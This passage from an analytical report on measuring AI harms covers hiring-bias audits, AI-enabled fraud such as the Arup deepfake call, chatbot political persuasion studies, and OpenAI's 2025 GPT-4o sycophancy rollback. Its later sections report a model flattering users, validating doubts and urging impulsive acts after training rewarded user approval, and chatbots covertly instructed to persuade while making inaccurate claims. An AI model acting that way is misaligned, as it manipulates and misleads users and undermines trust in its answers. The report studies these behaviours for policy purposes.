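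*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps, with the racial gap running in the opposite direction. Simple instructions not to discriminate worked in artificial tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Changing the models' internal representations of race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

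These audits support the conclusion that a language model can treat otherwise identical people differently and that a simple test may miss the difference. They do not support a general claim that language models disadvantage women or Black applicants. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

### Two percentage points, a million times

A difference of two percentage points in error rates can affect thousands of people when a model screens applicants on a large scale. Suppose a model screens a million qualified applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and wrongly rejects 10% of group A and 12% of group B. It turns away 50,000 people from group A and 60,000 from group B, with bias accounting for the extra 10,000 rejections.

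No single employer is likely to notice this bias. One with 100 qualified applicants from each group would expect to reject 10 from the first and 12 from the second, a gap that chance could easily produce. It would need about 3,800 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The gap would also pass a common US rule of thumb, which treats a practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Here the rates are 88% and 90%, a ratio of almost 98%. The company that supplies the model could detect the bias easily if it collected results from all its customers.

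The harm also depends on whether the errors fall on the same people. If five employers used unrelated systems, each with a 12% error rate, a qualified applicant from group B would have about a one in 40,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all five. If they used the same model and it judged her the same way each time, the chance would be 12%. The total number of wrongful rejections would be the same on average, but with the shared model, far more people would be rejected from every job they applied for.

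Most applicants also cannot tell whether bias affected their result. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, and the 10,000 people whom the bias excluded look just like the other 50,000 people in group B whom the model wrongly rejected. Even a regulator may struggle to detect discrimination. In July 2017 the Dutch tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks, and the director of the benefits office did not correct this until April 2019. Any measure that relies on complaints or reported incidents will therefore understate this kind of harm.

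Money is also a poor measure of this harm, since most of the wages a rejected applicant loses go to the person hired instead. In the Dutch case, the basic compensation scheme for children pays up to €10,000 depending on age, so a child who spent years in care gets the same sum under that scheme as a sibling in the same age group who stayed at home.

### Where the Dutch case falls on the severity scales

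The table places the whole scandal, including the harm done by officials and the law, on the main scales. The scandal would rank lower on some of them if only the harm done by the model counted.

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi rubric, financial loss | Level 4, severe | Compensation of €1.7 billion to parents |
| Delphi rubric, differential treatment | Level 3, substantial | A national agency discriminated as part of its routine work |
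| California's SB 53 | Not a catastrophic risk | No frontier model, no single incident, and no conduct on the act's list |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not severe harm | No known deaths or grave injuries in the thousands, and costs far below hundreds of billions of dollars |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Not covered | The system was not a general-purpose model |
| UN Guiding Principles, if a company had done the same | Severe | Grave effects on many people, some of them impossible to undo |

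The Delphi rubric rates an event by the highest level it reaches for any kind of harm, so the scandal counts as severe because of the financial harm, not the discrimination. The €1.7 billion is only a proxy for what families lost. The full redress bill of up to €11.6 billion is no better as a proxy, since it includes the cost of running the scheme. It would also fall into the gap between the rubric's fourth and fifth levels.

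If a frontier model had scored the applications instead, the losses might have met California's financial threshold, because €1.7 billion is more than $1 billion and a court could treat wrongly recovered benefits as lost property. The single-incident condition would be a serious obstacle, because the losses came from many thousands of decisions over several years. A lawyer could argue that one unlawful policy was one incident, but the case would still fail because discriminatory scoring is not on the act's list of conduct.

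OpenAI could add the losses together, but even the full redress budget is less than a tenth of $200 billion. The removal of children from their parents meets OpenAI's criterion on irremediable harm better than most financial losses do, but it doesn't make up for the financial shortfall. Under the UN principles, the removals could count as severe on their own, because no payment can restore the years a child spent away from home.

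## Fraud committed with AI

The harm from fraud is easier to measure in money than the harm from discrimination, because most victims know roughly how much they lost. But nobody knows how much of the world's fraud involves AI, or how much of it AI causes. Fraud is also a clear case of diffuse harm, because losses total many billions of dollars a year but almost every individual loss is tiny compared with California's $1 billion threshold.

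### What victims report

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. It was the first edition with figures for complaints related to AI (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

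| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
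| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI. The count therefore misses victims who never realised that a voice or photograph was fake. It may also include people who invested in a bogus company that claimed to trade with AI, even if the fraudsters used none. The first error is probably larger, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved.

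Hong Kong's police keep a narrower count that covers only frauds involving deepfakes. They recorded three between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators. In the first nine months of 2025, the police recorded 32,142 frauds of all kinds, with losses of HK$5.64 billion (about $720 million), according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. The largest fraud, at HK$145 million, involved a deepfake of someone the victim knew. Deepfakes may therefore be rare in Hong Kong's fraud cases but important in some of the largest ones.

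### Surveys, extrapolations and forecasts

Most victims never contact the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, with funding from banks, phone companies and Meta. About 6% said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. The responses imply 15.1 million victims and losses of about $68 billion. Only 13% of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement.

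The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, scaled up the FBI's figures about sevenfold to estimate losses of $148 billion from all online crime and $6.3 billion from fraud using AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The multiplier is about the same for both, so the AI estimate includes any errors in the FBI's labeling of fraud as AI-related and assumes that victims of AI fraud report it as often as victims of other online crime.

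The most careful global baseline comes from the research non-profit GovAI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime, which includes hacking as well as fraud, costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose or spend on recovery another $200 billion, and defence costs $100 billion.

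The estimate of individuals' losses starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans, who had lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of online crime. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted for inflation and divided by 30%, the share of cybercrime against individuals that these six kinds made up. They then scaled the result to the US adult population and, using GDP, to the world. But they report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Dividing by 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the worldwide total to about $740 billion. The worldwide total would still be inside their interval, but it depends heavily on this uncertain share.

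Consultancy forecasts are much higher. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (2025) gives a forecast of $10.5 trillion for 2025, about a tenth of world GDP and more than ten times the top of GovAI's interval. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security companies gain publicity from large figures. Such forecasts are not a sound measure of losses.

### The Arup video call

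In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message was about a secret transaction he had to carry out, the South China Morning Post reported. He was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. A police officer said everyone else on the call was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

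The fraudsters had made the deepfakes from video and audio available online. Police believe the call was prerecorded. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

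Criminals impersonated executives by email long before deepfakes existed, and in the FBI's figures, complaints that mention AI account for only 1% of losses from business email compromise. But the email alone had not convinced this employee, and the video seems to have overcome his doubts. The loss therefore probably would not have happened without AI, which makes it an AI harm by Hoffmann and Frase's test.

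Simple checks could have stopped the fraud. Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, and to confirm any request for money by phone. A recording could not have responded to a request to turn, and a call to the real finance chief would have exposed the fraud before any money moved. Arup said that its financial stability and operations were unaffected, according to Dezeen. The loss would be level 3, or substantial, on the Delphi rubric.

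### Cloned voices and false romances

Cloned voices account for little of the recorded loss. In a typical "distress" scam, a caller imitates a relative in trouble who needs money at once. In its section on AI, the FBI puts 2025 losses from such scams at just over $5 million, about a fifth of what Arup lost.

People lose much more money to long scams that begin with a friendship or romance and end in a fake investment. The fraudster contacts someone through a dating app or text message, gains their trust and directs them to a false cryptocurrency platform. The platform shows invented profits to persuade the victim to send more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudster demands taxes and fees, then disappears. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025.

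Scammers can use AI to generate faces and much of their conversation with targets. The Hong Kong Government reported that in October 2024 its police broke up a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to sell cryptocurrency investments across Asia, in a case involving more than HK$360 million (about $46 million). The FBI says that language models let scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

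Criminal groups in Southeast Asia already run scam conversations with human labour, much of it forced. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates that about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be working in scam operations against their will. If AI replaces these workers, trafficking could fall while fraud grows. If it makes each worker more profitable, both could grow. A count of money lost would not show whether trafficking had fallen or grown.

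### How much would have happened without AI

The loss caused by AI is what victims lost minus what they would have lost if criminals had not had AI. If a chatbot writes a message that a person would otherwise have written just as well, the difference is zero. OpenAI's net-new criterion similarly compares AI with the tools of 2021.

Reported IC3 losses rose 145% from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, mostly before generative AI was widely available. They rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. Since fraud was already growing quickly without generative AI, there is some reason for caution about attributing the later rise to it. But the later rise was larger in dollars, and it might have been smaller without AI.

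Average losses per complaint also don't consistently support the idea that AI makes each fraud more costly, although it could still increase the number of frauds. The average AI-related complaint involves about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the gap arises because investment fraud, which involves unusually large losses, makes up a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment frauds, the average is about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $119,000 overall. Among romance frauds, the average is lower for AI-related complaints, at $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

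A deepfake may also fail to defraud anyone. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong's police identified 21 online videos that impersonated officials or celebrities, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. Some victims may not have reported their losses.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data on total losses are too poor to show a gradual increase due to AI. They suggest watching for other signs, such as criminals discussing AI tools on forums or scam operations changing whom they hire, and having a standing panel of experts judge the combined evidence. The panel would have to account for AI's use in defence, which may help a large bank more than a small business.

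The harm AI causes could be larger or smaller than the FBI's $893 million. Some of that money would have gone to fraudsters even without AI, and other losses due to AI are missing because victims did not recognise the use of AI or did not report the crime.

### Fraud and California's $1 billion threshold

Even a very small effect of AI could exceed $1 billion over a year. If cybercrime costs $500 billion, an increase of 0.2% is enough. At the ends of GovAI's interval, the required increase would be 1% or 0.1%. But SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, and none of these losses both exceeds $1 billion and comes from one incident:

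| Loss | Amount | More than $1 billion? | A single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | $25.6 million | No | Probably, despite the 15 transfers |
| Hong Kong dating syndicate | Over $46 million | No | Doubtful, with victims in several places |
| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $893 million | No | No |
| Consumer Federation estimate for AI fraud, 2025 | $6.3 billion | Yes | No |
| All complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Yes | No |

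Exceeding the threshold would take 40 frauds the size of Arup's. A single digital theft can be large enough. In February 2025, hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. But they hacked one company, whereas a scammer usually has to deceive victims one at a time.

Besides being too small, the Arup fraud falls outside SB 53's definition because people directed it. The law counts theft only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. There is also no sign that the deepfakes came from a frontier model. A scam run entirely by a frontier model would be closer to the definition, but even if it took more than $1 billion in total, the developer could argue that each victim was a separate incident.

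### Lower severity or a different remedy

One defence of the exclusion is that losses spread across many people are less severe than a single loss of the same total. Half of the victims in Gallup's survey lost $500 or less, and the economy keeps working while they recover. A $1 billion attack on a payment system could also prevent people whose own money wasn't stolen from receiving wages or buying things, and the failure could spread to other companies.

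This argument is good on knock-on effects but poor on harm to victims. Arup lost $25.6 million without damage to its financial stability. At the survey's average loss of $5,578, about 4,600 people would together lose the same amount. In the survey, 46% said that a scam had caused their household at least moderate financial hardship, and 21% called the hardship severe. Nearly three-quarters reported harm to their mental health or wellbeing. A dollar taken from a household can therefore do more damage than a dollar taken from a large company, but a threshold based on the size of each incident would rank the company's loss as more severe.

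The better defence is that fraud needs a different remedy. It happens every day, so banks, phone companies and police can learn from early cases and prevent later ones. The FBI says one of its operations against cryptocurrency investment scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. A sudden catastrophe may provide no early cases to learn from, which is a reason to require precautions before release. A frontier developer also has limited control over fraud, because criminals can use smaller models or people instead.

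Reported losses have doubled since 2022 despite existing remedies, and some companies that could reduce fraud also profit from it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta, according to internal documents, projected earning about $16 billion in 2024 from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that safety rules built around single catastrophes may have a "blind spot" for cumulative harm. The single-incident condition would also exclude a large automated fraud even if the developer were the only company able to see the whole pattern, because the condition doesn't depend on who can best provide a remedy.

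Ordinary fraud needs different remedies from catastrophes, which is a good reason to keep it out of a law on catastrophes, but developers should still have some duty to reduce it. A threshold based on total yearly losses instead of a single incident would be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably measure how much of the total AI caused. A more practical rule would require developers to look for fraud by their users, close the accounts involved and warn banks or platforms, whatever the size of each loss.

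## Misinformation and political persuasion

The political harms of AI include misinformation, which is false or misleading content, and persuasion, which can work with true statements alone. These harms are harder to measure than fraud, where victims can usually say how much money they lost. A voter who sees a fake video of a candidate may ignore it, believe it, vote differently because of it, or stop trusting real videos, and no single unit covers all of these outcomes.

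### Exposure, belief, votes and trust

Exposure is the easiest part of political persuasion to measure. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That figure gives a rough idea of how much voters saw, but not of what they believed. A fake video could reach ten million people and convince only a few thousand, most of whom already planned to vote against the candidate it attacked.

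Researchers often measure belief by asking people to rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100 before and after a message. An average rise of three points could mean that everyone moved by three points or that one person in ten moved by thirty, and these two outcomes could affect an election very differently. Votes are secret, so studies mostly record how people say they intend to vote. Trust is even harder to measure because it can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers also cannot easily find an unaffected comparison group, since people may hear about deepfakes without seeing one.

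Even a well-measured change in belief may be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults for conversations with AI models, some of which tried to get them to sign a real petition. In two experiments, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but changed behaviour mainly among people who already did. The experiments compared only 15 and eight conditions respectively, too few to rule out a moderate correlation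 between the two effects, but they give no support for using a change in opinion to predict action.

### What a chatbot can do in one conversation

Two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots appeared in late 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues, who ran the *Nature* study, had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards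 Harris, while people who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved.

Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, said about one in ten participants there, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention. These are stated intentions, so they do not show how anyone voted.

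*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive, using more than 91,000 conversations between UK adults and 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that argued for a set position. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, their opinions moved by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

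Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to persuade, and further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, despite widespread fear of personalised propaganda. Training also raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier model or its developer's consent.

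Earlier experiments gave less reason for alarm. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and found that tailored messages and conversations were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements.

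More recent models have been more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, so its advantage probably comes from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

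### Accuracy, and how long the effect lasts

More persuasive models were often less accurate. In the *Science* study, 81% of all claims were rated accurate. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive configurations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Truthful persuasion may therefore work about as well, and a rule against false statements would not remove the risk of manipulation.

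People are bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether participants thought the speaker had lied. User complaints would therefore be a poor measure of how much misinformation a chatbot spreads.

Part of the effect wears off within weeks:

| Study | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect later |
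|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), UK political issues | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% left after one month, for GPT-4o |
| Chen and colleagues, US immigration policy | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

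The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign has to last only a few days to influence a vote. A lasting change in public opinion would probably require people to keep having such conversations.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. Chen and colleagues point out that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and that campaigns spend heavily on reaching voters. Including that cost, they estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary methods were much easier to expand. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia notes, and they heard from only one side, whereas in a real campaign rivals respond to each other.

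*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test outside the laboratory. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

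The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the campaign shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to make its argument. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added prompts to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the gap. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark of about 50 words may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

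The result is reassuring about a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, but the 95% confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. That range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to decide a close election. Velez and colleagues also tested only one issue, with deliberately mild instructions and models not trained to persuade. A company could try harder to persuade, though users might notice, since even the mild instructions made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

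Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a brief warning before the conversation cut the persuasive effect by nearly half. But if such warnings also lead people to discount accurate answers, they could add to the loss of trust.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Warnings about AI preceded the 2024 elections, and sixteen US states passed laws on its use in campaigns, according to PolitiFact. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, later found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. According to NPR (2024), Indonesia's Golkar party released a video in which an AI version of the dead dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon won the presidency, but this does not show that the video won him votes.

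The 2024 campaigns were hardly a test of AI-generated paid advertising. Deck puts 2026 spending on AI-generated advertisements at more than 3,000 times the previous figure, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $63,000 on them in 2024.

The 2026 midterms were a much larger trial. Groups linked to the Republican Party placed 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, and the party suffered heavy losses. Tuquero (2026) reports in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative group in Texas used AI-generated advertisements to distort the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that he was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and that he won.

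These results fit the argument that the fears were overblown. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters already see so many messages that AI content adds little, and that it is unclear why AI content should persuade better than authentic content. Few people seem to seek political advice from chatbots either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Users ask for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgements. An audit found that answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, were generally right 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. That is a good record for casual questions, but a voter given the wrong date could miss the election.

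Talarico's victory does not show that the deepfakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. National politics also affected the Republican losses, and nobody can observe how the same midterms would have gone without AI. Even if researchers could randomly choose which voters saw an advertisement, they would need about 39,000 people who saw it and 39,000 who did not for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point. They would need fewer if they had other information that predicted how people would vote.

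Election results also don't measure damage to trust. Experts quoted in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway…* (CNA, 2026) said the real harm may have been deeper divisions and lower trust. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports fears that voters will start to doubt real footage. If they do, a deepfake that fools nobody could still do harm by giving a politician an excuse to dismiss a genuine recording. These harms are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly expert judgement, and a fall in trust after an election full of deepfakes could have many other causes.

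The number of persuasive conversations may also grow. Campaigns increasingly use chatbots to talk to voters, according to *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026). Unlike the covert chatbot, a campaign's chatbot can raise politics openly and doesn't have to wait for an opening.

### Monitoring after release or counting the harm as severe

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The experiments weaken this argument because they show that a developer can measure how much a model changes people's minds in conversation. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's earlier assessment of o1, a 2024 model, for relying mainly on how persuasive people thought a message was, which rarely matches how much it persuades.

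A developer cannot know before release how many people will have such conversations or how those conversations will affect institutions. Tests cannot predict the death toll of a biological weapon either, yet OpenAI sets capability thresholds for biology. It could do the same for persuasion, although a threshold would be harder to justify without a clear path from changed opinions to severe harm.

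Monitoring catches some campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven invented journalists (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets had already published some of their work. Developers also cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded and trained to persuade, and a developer's monitoring offers little protection if the developer is behind the campaign. Velez and colleagues suggest outside audits for that case, since a chatbot can only push a political line through its answers, which others can examine.

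The case for counting this harm as severe in advance is that other protections depend on public knowledge and trust. Voters who cannot agree on what happened will find it harder to remove a bad government or correct a bad policy, and rebuilding trust could take many years. The UN approach to severity does not require proof that such damage is likely.

But this reasoning can lead people to assume an escalation that is only possible. The Delphi rubric puts widespread misinformation campaigns at level 2 and the worldwide collapse of democracy at level 5. The evidence from elections concerns the lower end of that range, and none of the experiments tested whether such campaigns lead to democratic collapse. The experts' high rating of false information therefore depends heavily on how likely they think that escalation is.

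A fair ranking would give this harm a wide range of severity. Nobody can measure the damage to trust, but ranking the harm last for that reason would treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. The evidence needed to rank it with the worst catastrophes does not yet exist. The EU's code already requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Other developers could run controlled conversation tests before release without first settling how severe the harm is, and the tests would cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model.

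## Harmful chatbot behaviour and sexualised images as reasons to stop a release

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Within four days it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people too much. Nobody had shown that the update killed or injured anyone. OpenAI then promised that bad behaviour by a model could block a release, without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

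### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's tests

Researchers call a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that its updated GPT‑4o model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

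The sycophancy came from changes to the model's training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

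OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version before release liked it. But the user trial and the training both treated users' approval as a sign of quality, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well in the trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it went ahead with the release.

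The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly concerned malicious users, but a sycophantic chatbot harms users who aren't trying to misuse it. OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but it used tests of faults such as deception mainly to track progress. The new version of its Preparedness Framework, nine days old when the release began, did not cover flattery.

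On Sunday night, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would act on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even if users liked the model. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to have volunteers try some models before release.

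This promise goes further than the Preparedness Framework in one way, because a fault can stop a release even if it could not lead to thousands of deaths. But OpenAI did not say how bad a fault must be, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken its promise. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, which is some evidence that behaviour now affects its release decisions.

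### More than a million users a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave three estimates of the share of users active in a given week who show signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of these estimates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users. The third can be converted in the same way.

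| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows gives 2.96 million, but some users appear in more than one row. The true total of flagged users is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, because the same person may appear in more than one week.

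The counts could also be badly wrong, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose that one user in 1,000, or 800,000 people, really shows a given sign, and that a detector finds 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 720,000 people correctly and about 799,000 by mistake, so more than half of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its own detector.

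Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT harmed these people. Many were surely in distress before they opened the app, and some may have gone to it for help and received it. To measure harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot or with a different version of it. OpenAI could get closer to an answer than anyone else, because it already gives different versions of a model to different users and could compare how they do afterwards. A count of users in distress does measure how many people a bad answer might reach, and that is a good reason to test the chatbot's answers.

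OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had cut the rate of undesirable responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% compared with the August version. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. For psychosis and mania, the share rose from 27% to 92%, and for emotional reliance, from 50% to 97%.

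These are large improvements by OpenAI's own standards, although the clinicians who rated the responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI published the reduction in bad responses in everyday use but not the rate, so nobody outside the company can say how many vulnerable people still get one. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week did, 12,000 people a week would receive a response that OpenAI considers wrong.

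In the same announcement, OpenAI expanded the tests it runs before every release, which already covered suicide and self-harm, to include emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. Nearly two months earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) had described a 120-day plan to add protections for teenagers and to pass some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer and apply safety rules more consistently.

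### Raine and the cases that followed

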